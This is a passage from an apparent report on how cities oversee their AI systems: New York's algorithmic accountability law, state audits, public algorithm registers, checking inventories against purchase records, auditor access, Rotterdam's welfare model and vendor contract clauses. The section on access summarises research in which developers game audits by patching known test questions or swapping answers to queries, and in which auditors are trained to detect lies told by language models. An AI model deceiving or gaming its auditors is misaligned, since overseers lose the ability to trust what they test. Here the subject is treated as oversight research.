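Gutiérrez wanted a separate office established by law. In February 2024, she introduced New York City Council's *Int. No. 199*, which proposed an "office of algorithmic data integrity" to assess tools before agencies used them, look for discrimination and investigate complaints. At a hearing on 28 October 2024, OTI opposed the bill as drafted. Its representative, Alex Foard, argued that the bill "may unintentionally dismantle" OTI's work on an AI risk assessment and the staffing for the city's annual report on algorithmic tools. The citymeetings.nyc transcript of his testimony, *Feedback on Introduction 199*, also records his worry that the office would take over powers that belong to the city's Commission on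 Human Rights.

Foard had a point about the text, since the bill would have moved the annual report to the new office and given that office a power to investigate discriminatory outcomes that overlapped with the commission's. Gutiérrez was not persuaded. In citymeetings.nyc's *Discussion of Intro 199 and the proposed Office of Algorithmic Data* (2024), she asked what harm the bill would do and said she thought the mayor supported a similar office at state level. Foard replied that OTI very much supported the goal and was building the risk assessment process in the second year of its action plan.

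Darío Maestro of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a campaign group, took the other side at the same hearing. citymeetings.nyc's *Discussion on the role of the Office of Algorithmic Data Integrity* (2024) reports that he called OTI's record of carrying out AI laws "somewhat erratic". He accepted that duties might overlap and that a new office would take time to build, but still preferred one. A later audit gives him some support. In April 2026, 18 months after Foard's testimony, state auditors found that OTI was still developing its risk assessment process. There was therefore no finished process for the bill to disrupt, though it might have delayed that work further.

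The council passed an amended version on 25 November 2025 by 48 votes to 0, together with two related bills. The package is known as the GUARD Act, short for Guaranteeing Unbiased AI Regulation and Disclosure. Its parts became Local Laws 188, 193 and 195 of 2025:

- Local Law 188 creates the Office of Algorithmic Accountability.
- Local Law 193 requires basic standards for agencies' use of AI.
- Local Law 195 requires the office to publish a list of the AI systems it has assessed before their launch.

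A release from Gutiérrez and the New York City Council described the new body as "an independent Office of Algorithmic Data Accountability" that would audit, monitor and regulate agencies' tools. The council's general announcement of the day's votes (New York City Council, 2025) lists the office's duties but does not call it independent. The bill that Gutiérrez introduced in 2024 shows how much the word "independent" left unspecified.

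Under that bill, the commissioner of the city's technology department, which had become part of OTI in 2022, would have set up the office in consultation with the commissioner of investigation. The mayor would have appointed the director. The bill gave the director no fixed term and listed no grounds for dismissal. If the director resigned or lost the job, the bill only required the mayor to name a successor within 90 days. The technology commissioner could have assigned staff to the office, but the bill guaranteed it no budget.

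The director's access would have depended largely on the goodwill of agencies and vendors. The director could analyse tools and data "provided to the office by an agency", in collaboration with that agency, but the bill did not expressly let the director demand anything an agency held back or test a vendor's product against the vendor's wishes. The bill's strongest provision required the director to post recommendations and a summary of findings on the office's website every quarter and send them to the mayor and the council speaker, except where other laws forbade disclosure.

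Under these rules, the office would have been less independent than the hypothetical Algorithm Commissioner with her six-year term. It would have been a control office with a good right to publish. The amendments may have strengthened it. intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024) summarises the version that passed, under which the office can conduct "corrective action" on an agency's use of a tool, a power missing from the 2024 draft. But the summary does not cover who appoints or dismisses the director, who sets the budget, or what happens if an agency refuses to hand over evidence. If Local Law 188 kept the original rules on these points, the office is independent of the agencies it reviews but not of the mayor who leads them.

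Some of the office's duties also conflict. City & State reports that the office would help agencies deploy new systems, but also assess their risks and investigate claims of discrimination. An employee who helped the housing department introduce a tool might later have to investigate a complaint about it. The office could reduce the problem by giving the two jobs to different people, but that is hard with a small staff.

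Maestro criticized the legislation for lacking specific audit criteria and failing to settle the standards for using AI. Without criteria, a director could approve a tool after a short conversation, and that would count as an assessment just as a long test would. John Paul Farmer, de Blasio's former chief technology officer, worried more about speed. He asked whether City Hall would include the office in its main decisions and whether low-risk trials could go ahead without long delays.

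Farmer's questions are fair, since residents also lose something when the review of a harmless tool is slow. But the more closely the office is involved in City Hall's decisions, the harder it is for it to criticise them afterwards. The office can probably do the most good as a well-informed control office that catches bad tools early, with the comptroller or another outside auditor checking its work.

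### An overdue office and two state audits

The law required the city to create the office by June 2026. In July, City Hall said that work was moving ahead and that the budget included six posts. At the end of August, Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reported that the city had announced nothing more about the office's work or plans. The NYC Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI) compiled the latest annual list of algorithmic tools, published in March as *LL35 Report 2025* (2026).

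Six people will have to choose carefully what to examine. If a proper pre-deployment review takes two people six weeks, three pairs working 48 weeks a year could complete 24 reviews, but only if they spent no time on complaints, public questions or reports to the council. A city with hundreds of tools would need a way to pick the riskiest ones, and the people who pick them would need to know what each tool does.

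The State Comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, has audited the city's AI governance from outside city government. Voters across New York State elect him, so his job does not depend on the mayor or the council. His office's first audit of the subject, published in 2023, covered January 2019 to November 2022 and sampled agencies including the police, the schools and the Administration for Children's Services, which protects children from abuse and neglect. It found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to AI. Agencies had to report certain uses of AI each year but had no rules or guidance on how to use it. The audit period includes the algorithms officer's entire time in the post, which suggests that the post achieved little.

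The audit recommended adopting a common framework for AI, identifying gaps in existing policies and introducing policies that would make governance effective. The State Comptroller published a follow-up on 27 August 2026. According to Smart Cities Dive, the follow-up found that OTI had only partially implemented all three recommendations. OTI had still not finished its requirements for approving AI tools, its procedures for ensuring good data, its definition of acceptable use or its work on monitoring systems for accuracy and bias.

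"Partially implemented" can describe anything from work that has just begun to work that is nearly finished. The city had made real progress by publishing preliminary guidance on generative AI, convening a steering committee and beginning a risk assessment process. But many of the checks depended on agencies' cooperation. Route Fifty reports that agencies took part in risk assessments on a "consultative or voluntary basis" and decided for themselves which tools to report. An agency that wants to hide a tool can therefore leave it out. The city also had no complete inventory and no formal way for the public to raise concerns about AI.

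OTI answered that it was reviewing the report and pointed to the record number of tools in its March list. That number may have risen because agencies report more honestly or because they use more AI, and it is impossible to tell which from the list alone.

The State Comptroller is close to fully independent of the city, but like the city's own comptroller with MyCity, he could not make OTI act. Three years after the first audit, OTI had not finished carrying out any of the recommendations. A list of the tools in use and a way for residents to complain would have been useful under any mayor and with any generation of models, though OTI could say in its defense that AI changed enormously in those years and that a new mayor took over in January 2026.

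### Independence without technical skill

An overseer can be fully independent and still miss most of what it is looking for. The State Comptroller's audit of 2 December 2025 gives an example. It examined how New York City enforced Local Law 144, which covers private employers that use software to help decide whom to hire or promote, but not the city's own systems. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that employers must arrange an independent bias audit of such a tool every year, publish the audit and tell candidates that they use the tool.

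The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. Employers don't appoint its staff or fund it, so it is independent of the companies it checks. The department received only two complaints about hiring tools from July 2023 to June 2025, the period the state auditors reviewed. Hoodline (2026) reports that the auditors identified at least 17 potential cases of noncompliance among the companies they examined.

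Two complaints in two years are weak evidence that employers obeyed the law, because rejected applicants who do not know that software scored their applications have no reason to complain about it. An employer that fails to give candidates the required notice also makes a complaint less likely. New York's new AI office will face the same problem if it relies on complaints, because residents often do not know that an algorithm played a part in a decision about them.

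The auditors urged the department to handle complaints better, investigate more on its own initiative and strengthen its technical review. The department needs technical knowledge even to decide whether the law covers a piece of software. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, calls that question "highly fact-specific". An inspector who can read a privacy notice but not a model's documentation may have to accept the employer's description of the tool.

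Lack of skill may not explain the whole gap. The 17 cases were only potential violations, and the department might have cleared them on closer inspection. Even a department with plenty of experts would find little if it waited for complaints. According to DCI Consulting, the city agreed to adopt most of the recommendations. DLA Piper expects more frequent investigations and higher penalties, of up to $1,500 per violation per day, and mentions interviews and demonstrations of the tools. Demonstrations should help, but an employer or vendor can choose which examples to show, so inspectors also need to run their own.

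## Finding out which AI systems a city runs

An overseer cannot examine a system it does not know about, so oversight usually begins with an inventory of the AI systems the city uses. The city defines what counts as AI, and a central office asks each department which of its systems fit. The departments describe those systems, the office edits the descriptions, and the city publishes the inventory. A system can be left out at any of these steps, and outsiders will not notice unless they can compare the inventory with another source.

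### How New York makes its list

The law behind New York City's annual list of algorithmic tools, New York City Council's *Local Law No. 35* (2022), excludes spreadsheets, spellcheckers and tools that only serve internal management, such as ordering office supplies. OTI turns the legal definition into a three-part test in New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026):

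1. **Data analysis:** the tool uses machine learning, AI, predictive analytics or a similar method.
2. **Decision-making:** it makes or helps to make decisions about policies and how to carry them out.
3. **Public impact:** those decisions materially affect the public's rights, liberties, benefits, safety or interests.

A tool has to pass all three parts. In OTI's worked examples, a chatbot for residents and a machine-learned risk score that determines who can get a service both pass. An online benefits form that applies criteria from state law fails the first part, because lawmakers fixed the criteria in advance. Such a form could still turn away eligible people if a programmer entered the wrong income limit. A model that predicts which city vehicles will break down fails the third part. That result seems right for office cars but doubtful for ambulances.

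Amsterdam uses a different definition. It lists a welfare application form that uses a decision tree to grant some applications automatically, and classes the form as an "impactful" algorithm. If the form applies fixed rules, it would not meet New York's definition. One city's list may therefore be longer than another's only because its definition is broader.

Which systems get listed also depends on which offices the central office asks to report. In October 2024, OTI told the City Council that it had worked with 45 agencies the year before and had recently asked 24 more offices to join, including the council itself, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Local Law 35 reporting on algorithmic tools* (2024). For 2025, 58 agencies took part, but the council and four of the five borough presidents did not.

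Staff in each agency then have to recognise which of their tools qualify, which is hard if a vendor adds an AI feature to software the agency bought years ago. Thirty-nine of the 58 agencies reported no tools for 2025, including the housing authority and the departments of buildings, finance and sanitation. Some of those reports are probably accurate, but others may reflect a narrow reading of the test. Local Law 35 sets no penalty for leaving a tool out.

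OTI edits the descriptions, but editing cannot reveal tools that agencies never mentioned, and it misses some mistakes. For example, the MyCity chatbot's type of computation is listed as "ranking", although the entry describes it as producing text using one of OpenAI's language models.

Agencies can also leave tools out of the published list, because the law forbids them to disclose information that would endanger public safety or interfere with an active investigation. The exemption is reasonable, but a city could still publish the number of tools it withholds. The New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's *Summary of Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* for 2021 had one column for tools identified and another for tools reported, and the two matched for every agency. The 2025 report has only the column for tools reported, so readers cannot tell whether agencies withheld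 any.

The list also comes out late. A tool that an agency began using in January 2025 first appeared on it 14 months later, in March 2026, and the MyCity chatbot was listed only after the city had shut it down. The New York City Council now requires the new Office of Algorithmic Accountability to list the systems it has assessed. That list could give earlier notice, but it will leave out any system the office has not examined.

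### What an entry contains

Local Law 35 requires agencies to give a tool's name, purpose, data, use, vendor and starting date. OTI has expanded this to 18 fields. After four public sessions in Queens libraries in 2025, it added questions about how often an agency uses a tool and how much the tool does without an employee. OTI distinguishes four levels of autonomy:

- **Informative:** employees may use or ignore the output.
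- **Supervised:** the tool acts only with an employee's permission.
- **Monitored:** the tool acts unless an employee overrides it.
- **Fully autonomous:** the tool acts without any employee.

These levels are a poor guide to risk. The comptroller's website translation is classed as "fully autonomous", while a model that ranks child-protection investigations is classed as only "informative". The Administration for Children's Services uses that model to choose about 3,000 of some 50,000 investigations a year for an extra quality review. The reviewers never see the scores, so they can't choose to disregard them. An overseer with time to examine only one of the two systems should probably choose the child-protection model.

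Old entries are worth keeping because they show how a system has changed. In the 2021 report, the same model predicted severe harm to a child within 18 months, but in the latest entry the period is 24 months. An overseer who compares the two can see that the agency changed what the model predicts and ask whether it retested the model. The entries don't show this, since none of the 18 fields is for an error rate, a test result or a cost.

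### From 21 tools to 86

The number of tools on New York's list has risen every year:

| Year covered | Tools reported | Agencies reporting at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 21 | 11 |
| 2022 | 31 | 11 |
| 2023 | 46 | 14 |
| 2024 | 55 | 13 |
| 2025 | 86 | 19 |

The 2021 figure is not comparable with the rest because agencies were following an earlier executive order that year. They reported only "high-priority" tools, which used AI or machine learning, or handled personal information. The rise from 21 to 31 may therefore come entirely from the change of rules.

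The increase from 55 to 86 tools is harder to attribute to new offices joining the list. OTI marks only two offices as new to reporting for 2025: the actuary, which listed no tools, and the city comptroller, which listed two. The other 29 additional tools came from agencies that had reported before. But a tool that is new to the list may have been in use for years. The comptroller's office, for example, has used Google Translate since January 2014.

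Sorting the entries by date of first use would separate new use from late reporting, since the change from one year to the next has three parts:

change in the list = tools first used this year + older tools listed for the first time − tools no longer listed

OTI publishes the list as an open data set, so anyone can do this calculation. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection listed software for planning inspectors' routes in 2021 and nothing for 2025. The department may have stopped using the software or decided that the software no longer met the definition.

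The list's growth means that more agencies now describe more tools in public, which is useful. But nobody knows how many tools the city has in total, so there is no way to tell what share of them the list contains. The State Comptroller has found the city's inventory incomplete.

### Amsterdam, Helsinki and the Dutch national register

Amsterdam and Helsinki launched public registers of their algorithms on 28 September 2020. The Finnish company Saidot developed both, according to The Next Web's *Amsterdam and Helsinki become first cities to launch open AI registers*. *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register's success* (2026), on the Dutch government site Digital Government, dates both registers to 2019, perhaps because the work began then. Visitors to Amsterdam's register could read a short overview of a system or a more detailed description, and could send the city feedback, according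 to Amsterdam Smart City.

Amsterdam merged its register into the Dutch national one on 1 January 2025, which reduced its management costs. Each entry shows when the city last updated the entry and whether the system is in development, in use or out of use. New York's report covers only tools that agencies have already used, so an overseer can learn about a system earlier from the Dutch register. The Dutch register also keeps a record of abandoned systems, such as Smart Check, which Amsterdam used to select welfare applications for investigation.

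Many of Amsterdam's entries are incomplete, however. The impact assessment field often reads "Field not filled in", even for a face-comparison system that the city uses to catch people registering under someone else's identity. The city may have done an assessment and not recorded it, but an overseer would have to ask. In another entry, the city describes a waste-detection algorithm as having a low impact but categorizes it as "impactful".

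By April 2026, more than 500 Dutch public bodies had published over 1,300 algorithms in the national register. Registration is voluntary, and the ten largest cities differ widely in how many algorithms they register. *Naleving van de AVG omtrent algoritmen bij de tien grootste gemeenten* (Bagchi, 2025), compiled for the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, lists 66 entries for Amsterdam, 41 for Utrecht, 37 for The Hague, 18 for Rotterdam, one for Almere, and none for Breda or Nijmegen.

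These differences reflect how cities register algorithms more than how they use them. Nearly all Dutch municipalities use algorithms for parking control, as Bagchi points out, but only some register them. Breda had no entries, although journalists had found that it was using data searches without a legal basis to look for fraud in poor neighbourhoods. Rotterdam's court of audit identified at least 60 advanced and possibly risky algorithms in the city. Even if all 18 of Rotterdam's entries were among those 60, the register would contain only 30 per cent of them.

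A question to ministers published by the Tweede Kamer (2021), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, criticised Rotterdam for still having no overview of its own algorithms. Utrecht has a public list of algorithms. In December 2025, Rekenkamer Utrecht's *Publiekssamenvatting rekenkamerrapport 'Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes'* (2025) welcomed the list but found it too general. The court of audit added that the city had not made clear which algorithms belonged on it.

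Bagchi wants the government to make registration compulsory. In September 2025, the responsible minister decided against this for the time being (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2025). He preferred common standards that auditors could check, and asked the government's audit service to test the register's quality and completeness. A legal duty would make an empty page like Breda's harder to defend. But New York has had such a duty since 2022 and still has gaps, so the Netherlands would need the completeness test either way.

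### National and state evidence on self-reporting

Evidence from national government suggests that voluntary publication can miss most AI systems. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 national government organisations which AI systems they used or had used. They named 433, but only 5 per cent of these, about 22, were in the national register.

That percentage somewhat overstates the gap. The 433 include 167 experiments and 141 systems that the organisations had already stopped using. About two thirds of the systems mainly improved internal processes and had no direct impact on the public. Even if only the remaining third, about 144 systems, belonged in the register, and all 22 published systems were among them, the published share would be about 15 per cent.

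The organisations reported the 433 systems themselves, so the true number may be higher. They evidently told the Netherlands Court of Audit about many systems they had not described to the public. The Court also found that they had an incentive to classify systems as low risk, because high-risk systems will have to meet extra conditions under European law. A city department that expects a long review for every "high-risk" tool has the same incentive.

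New York State's first inventory, published in December 2025, listed 19 programs from 13 of the state's roughly 100 agencies. The state's technology office had not independently validated the entries. Its director acknowledged that the list was probably "smaller than it should be" and guessed that agencies had withheld some tools for safety or privacy reasons.

The low number alone does not prove that agencies failed to report, because many may have had nothing that met the definition. *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, 2026) provides better evidence by identifying omissions from the inventory. The Department of Motor Vehicles listed two AI tools but left out the facial recognition it had used since 2010 to detect fraud. The inventory also omitted chatbots used by at least seven county social services departments. One of those counties said it had not taken part but would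 do so in the next round.

### Checking the list against other records

An overseer can test a city's AI inventory by looking for AI in records that departments keep for other reasons, starting with purchase records. The overseer searches contracts, invoices and grants for the names of known AI vendors and for words such as "recognition" or "prediction", then checks each result against the inventory's definition. Zou did something similar with state contracts and showed that the State Police and the state's homeland security department both used Dataminr, an AI service that monitors for threats, but the state's inventory listed only the homeland security department's use.

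A city may pay for an AI system with a grant instead of its own budget, so an overseer who searches only the city's own spending could miss it. New York State, for example, funds licence plate readers and gunshot detectors for local police, and the agency that distributes the money says it does not track recipients' use of AI.

Purchase records also miss tools that cost nothing and tools that staff build themselves. Microsoft gave OTI 50 free trial licences for its Copilot assistant, and at least five of the six tools listed by the Administration for Children's Services have no vendor. Software licence records can fill part of the gap because they list the products employees have accounts for, including free trials. The product settings show which AI features an administrator has switched on.

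Network records show which outside services the city's computers connect to. If a department that reported no AI connects to a chatbot provider hundreds of times a day, the overseer has a reason to ask why. The overseer needs only the destination and number of connections, not what employees typed. The employees may be drafting emails, which many inventories would not count. The records will also miss systems that contractors run for the city on their own networks. To find models built in-house, the overseer may have to look through the jobs scheduled on the city's servers or ask the analysts who write them.

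### Estimating how many tools are missing

Two lists made in different ways also allow a rough estimate of how many tools neither contains. Suppose the departments of a hypothetical city list 60 tools. The overseer's search of purchase records finds 40, and 24 of these are also on the departments' list. The departments therefore reported 24 of the 40 purchased tools, or 60 per cent. If they reported 60 per cent of all tools as well, their 60 tools are 60 per cent of the total:

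estimated total = 60 × 40 / 24 = 100

The two lists together contain 76 different tools (60 + 40 − 24) out of an estimated 100, so about 24 are on neither list. The number on both lists is also 24, but this is a coincidence. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish there are, by marking some, putting them back and checking what share of a second catch is marked.

Even under ideal conditions, numbers this small leave enough room for chance that the true total could be anywhere between about 80 and 120. The overseer also has to recognise the same tool under different names. New York's children's agency called its risk model the "Severe Harm Predictive Model" in 2021 and now calls it the "Accelerated Safety Analysis Protocol (ASAP) Tool". If the overseer in the example missed four such matches, the overlap would fall to 20 and the estimate would rise to 120.

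The most important assumption is that the lists are independent, meaning that a tool's presence in the purchase records makes it neither more nor less likely that a department reports it. That is often false. A tool with a large contract has a project manager and a budget line, so the department remembers it, while a free tool may appear in neither place. The same results could then come from a city with 150 tools:

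| | Openly bought tools | Other tools | All tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| In use | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Reported by departments | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Found in purchase records | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| On both lists | 24 | 0 | 24 |

Departments in this city report 60 per cent of the openly bought tools but only 30 per cent of the other tools. The overseer gets the same counts as before (60, 40 and 24) and so estimates 100 tools, with 24 on neither list, when in fact 74 are on neither list. The estimate is too low when departments are more likely to report openly bought tools.

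The estimate can also be too high. This happens if analysts carefully report the models they build while other departments forget software they bought, because the two lists then overlap less than they would by chance. A third list, from licences or network records, helps the overseer tell whether the estimate is too high or too low. If departments reported most of the purchased tools but few of those that turned up only in the licence records, the first estimate was probably too low.

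The overseer can act before settling the total. The purchase search has already found 16 tools that the departments did not report (40 − 24), and the overseer can ask about each by name. If a department thought a tool fell outside the definition, the city can clarify the definition. If the department did not know that the tool used AI, the city can ask the vendor to declare it in the next contract.

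## Giving the overseer access to the system

Once an overseer knows that a city uses an AI system, it needs enough access to find out how the system behaves. It may get only documents, or it may also be able to query the running system, copy the model, see the training data and learn what happened to the people the system scored. Readers of an audit should know which of these the auditors had. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that nobody can interpret the results properly without knowing this.

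### From documents to case outcomes

Documents show what a system is for, which data it uses and what the operator believes about it. Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology*, for example, recounts how Rotterdam's court of audit analysed the variables in the city's welfare model and pointed to fluency in Dutch as a possible source of discrimination. But documents cannot show that the running system matches its description. They can also be hard to get, as the auditors of New York's MyCity chatbot found.

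With query access, often called black-box access, the overseer submits inputs and records the outputs. Anyone can do this with a public chatbot, but a risk score has no public page, so the operator has to provide a test account or run invented files through the system for the overseer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats query access as the minimum for an informative audit because such access gives concrete evidence about the specific system.

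Queries can prove that a fault exists but not that there are no others. There are too many possible inputs to try them all, so auditors mostly find the failures they think to look for. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the test questions can correct the system's answers to them and leave the underlying flaw in place. Auditors also struggle to examine the parts of a system separately using only queries. When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, they cannot tell from queries alone whether its search or its language model was at fault. An overseer who can also see the passages the search fetched can usually tell, without access to the language model's internals.

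With a copy of the model, the overseer can run as many tests as it likes without the operator watching, on a version that does not change between tests. It can also examine the model's internal calculations. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to users' political views. If nobody could tell from the chatbot's calculations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be better evidence against pandering than a set of sample conversations. The copy may differ from the version in daily use, so the overseer should run some of the same files through both.

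Training data shows which people the model learned from and what label each person had. In Rotterdam, these were people the city had already investigated, and the label "fraud" covered honest mistakes as well as deliberate cheating. An overseer could not have discovered either fact from the model's scores.

An overseer needs case outcomes to find out whether the system was right. Suppose a system flags 100 of 1,000 women and 50 of 1,000 men. If investigators find violations in 60 of the flagged women's files and 20 of the flagged men's, the system has wrongly flagged 40 women and 30 men. If they instead find violations in 20 of the women's files and 40 of the men's, it has wrongly flagged 80 women and 10 men. The scores are identical in both cases, so an overseer who could only query the system could not tell the cases apart. Even case outcomes are incomplete, because they usually cover only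 people who were investigated.

### Which access is worth asking for?

Casper and colleagues favour broad access, including to a model's inner workings and information about its development. Much of their evidence concerns attacks on advanced models, where an auditor wants to find the worst thing a system could do. Three of them work at Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models and so benefits from better access. Later research suggests that a city overseer can often do well with less access.

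Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how much of a model's inner workings the auditors could see, how many queries they could make and how much computing power they had. In one task, the auditors estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. Seeing inside the model reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the auditor had enough computing power. This makes sense because the gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain the information the auditor needs.

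Access mattered much more when the developer cheated. In another task, the developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input. Auditors who saw only yes-or-no predictions scored 0.50 at spotting the swapped answers, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.50 is no better than guessing. Making more queries didn't help. Full access to the model's internals raised the average score by about 0.19.

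More access can even make auditors less accurate. Goyal and colleagues also trained auditors to detect lies by four large language models. With full access and the most data, the auditors scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on but averaged only 0.67 on other kinds. On some of those other kinds, they did worse with more access, perhaps because they had learned details specific to the kind they had trained on.

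The first two tasks used tiny models with five inputs and artificial data, so the exact figures will not carry over to a welfare department, though the general pattern probably will. An overseer who suspects that a score flags one group more than another should ask for thousands of queries before asking to see the model's inner layers. If the overseer fears that the operator will swap the model's answers, running a copy itself is a simpler remedy than inspecting the inner layers, because the operator then cannot swap them.

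### What Rotterdam released and when

Journalists obtained material on Rotterdam's welfare model in stages, which shows what each kind of access adds. The city built the model with the consultancy Accenture and used it from 2017 to 2021 to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients for investigation. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, asked for details of such systems across Europe. Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam was willing to share its code, according to the newsroom's *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023).

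The city first sent the source code used to train the model, a list of variables with their relative importance, performance evaluations and a handbook for its data scientists. The journalists could see that the model used 315 variables, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. They could not calculate any scores because the file containing the trained model was missing. Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* describes the work at this stage as a partial audit.

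The code included a script to check whether people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status were over-represented among the highest scores. The handbook did not mention the script, and the city confirmed that it had not used it, although it said that similar internal assessments had led it to suspend the model. An auditor with only the code might have wrongly assumed that the city had run this check.

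The journalists spent about a year trying to get the model file. Pulitzer Center's *How We Did It* (2023), written by a member of the team, describes two compromises that fell through. In the first, the city would have created synthetic data (made-up records that resemble real ones) so that the journalists could train a similar model, but they would have learned about that model rather than the one the city had used on its residents. In the second, better compromise, the journalists would have run tests on the real training data in the city's basement, on a computer with no network connection, and taken away only aggregate results.

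In September 2022, an independent committee heard the journalists' appeal. Its chairwoman asked whether the city could send her the model file as a PDF, which suggests such requests were new. Days later, the city agreed to hand over the file. Lighthouse Reports links this to the prospect of court action, and the timing supports that. The team also believes it would never have got the file without the informal negotiations. The city says it wanted to be open and to learn from others.

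Access to the model let the journalists score the same person twice, changing only one characteristic, such as gender. Those tests showed that the model discriminated. The city still refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts of each variable instead. When the journalists inspected the file behind the charts, they found that the city had accidentally included the real records, without names, phone numbers or postcodes.

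| Material | How the journalists got it | Question it helped to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Code, variable list, evaluations and handbook | City released them after the first request | What did the city build, and with which personal data? |
| Trained model | City released it after an appeal hearing | Which characteristics raise or lower a score? |
| Training data | City disclosed it by accident | Whom did the model learn from, and how did it score them? |
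| Case outcomes for each group | City refused, citing privacy | Whom did the model flag wrongly? (Still unanswered) |

The refusal to release outcome data limited the investigation more than any other refusal. The journalists could show that women received higher scores than men, but not whether investigators found violations by women more often. According to The Markup's *It takes a small miracle to learn basic facts about government algorithms* (2023), six years passed between the model's launch and the publication of the findings. An official overseer should not have to depend on a freedom-of-information appeal and a clerical error to examine a city's own model, but it may well have to if the city has not secured access from its vendor.

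### Writing access into the contract

A city has the most power over a vendor before it signs the contract. Amsterdam began drafting standard terms for algorithmic systems in late 2019, with help from lawyers, suppliers and developers, according to *Public procurement conditions for trustworthy AI and algorithmic systems*. The terms separate what the public may need to know from what a vendor may reasonably want to keep secret. They do this by distinguishing three kinds of information:

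- **Procedural transparency** covers the system's purpose, the categories of data, the choices and assumptions made in development, and the risks the vendor identified. The city may publish all of this.
- **Technical transparency** covers the source code, the development data, the specifications and the system's performance. The city may ask for it only for an audit and must normally keep trade secrets confidential.
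- **Explainability** covers the main factors behind an individual decision, and what would have to change for the result to be different. The city may share this information, including with a resident who challenges the decision.

Gemeente Amsterdam's *Contractbepalingen in aanvulling op de GIBIT*, a draft supplement to the city's general terms for buying IT, requires vendors to cooperate with audits "at all times" (translated from Dutch), make their staff available for interviews and give access to their premises. A vendor that doesn't want the city to hold its source code can give the code to an independent auditor chosen by the city, but must pay any extra cost. The city may publish the audit's conclusions even if the vendor claims they are confidential.

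The lawyer Jeroen Naves later worked with the European Commission to develop Amsterdam's terms into common European clauses, as Living-in.EU's *New Version of AI Clauses available for discussion* explains. The result, the Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), is a working document that cities can choose to use.

| | Amsterdam's draft terms | European model clauses |
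|---|---|---|
| Audits | At most one per calendar year | One per calendar year, or after a substantial modification |
| Technical material | Source code and development data for an audit | Detailed documentation on delivery; source code named only in an optional clause on explaining decisions |
| Changes to the system | A vendor that maintains the system must report new risks | Vendor must update the documentation at least after every substantial modification |
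| Subcontractors | No express duty to cooperate | No express duty to cooperate |
| Publication | City may publish the conclusions | City may publish the conclusions |

Neither text handles model changes well. Suppose a city audits a chatbot in January, and in March the vendor replaces the language model inside it. Under Amsterdam's draft, the city would have to wait until the next calendar year for another audit. Under the European clauses, it could act sooner, but only if the change is "substantial", meaning that the vendor did not foresee it in the original assessment and that it affects compliance with the clauses or alters the system's purpose. The vendor will usually be the first to judge this, and it has little reason to invite another audit. A city could avoid disputes over which changes are substantial by requiring notice before every change of model. It could also have the vendor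 keep the old version running for a few weeks, so that an overseer can put the same questions to both.

The lack of a duty on subcontractors matters most for chatbots, which small vendors often build on a large company's language model. A vendor cannot give the overseer access to parts of the model that it cannot access itself. The contract should therefore require the vendor either to obtain the same audit rights from its subcontractors or to declare before signing which parts nobody will be able to inspect. A large model company may well refuse a single city's request, but the city would at least know this before it bought the system.

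Both texts also give the audit right to the city as the customer, which in practice may mean the department that runs the system. The customer "may decide" to use an independent auditor but does not have to. An elected comptroller with a strong mandate could therefore still need the department's help to get into the vendor's office. The simplest solution is to name the overseer in the contract and let it use the audit right without the department's consent.

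Amsterdam's draft also normally makes the city destroy a vendor's trade secrets after an audit, which would make it hard for anybody to re-check the work. Once the contract ends, the vendor only has to make an effort to provide information and can charge a reasonable fee. An overseer who takes up complaints about a system the city has just replaced may therefore get less information than one who examined it during the contract.

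New clauses also do not change contracts a city has already signed. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells criticises the commentary published with the European clauses for giving little help in fitting them into the rest of a contract. Without that help, a small city with no specialist lawyers might copy the clauses and leave the technical annexes half empty.

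### San José's vendor fact sheet

San José, California, asks vendors for basic facts before it buys an AI system. The city's *AI Reviews & Inventory* describes a pilot in which vendors help complete a "Vendor AI FactSheet". The form covers the system's purpose, training data, test data, inputs and outputs, performance, possible biases and the conditions in which it works well or badly. It also covers whether the vendor or an independent party has published a report on accuracy and discrimination. The city's Digital Privacy Office uses the answers to decide whether to approve the system, and publishes them.

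A completed sheet for the Google tool that translates messages to the city's helpline shows how useful this can be. It gives the tool's scores on BLEU, a standard measure of how closely a machine translation matches a reference translation. English to Vietnamese scored 74, but Vietnamese to English scored only 34, at the lower end of what the sheet calls "understandable to good". The weaker direction is the one that carries a Vietnamese speaker's request to the staff. The city approved the tool but recommended improving that direction. (The sheet also warns that Google discourages comparing BLEU scores across languages, so the gap may look larger than it is.)

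The sheet also has limits. It offers only an inference about the conditions in which the tool works best, noting that no specific documentation was provided. Its figures were also produced by somebody other than the overseer, so a fact sheet is most useful as a list of claims to test. The city keeps files of sentence pairs that outside auditors could examine, and a Vietnamese speaker could learn more from marking 200 real messages than from the BLEU score.

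### What European authorities can demand

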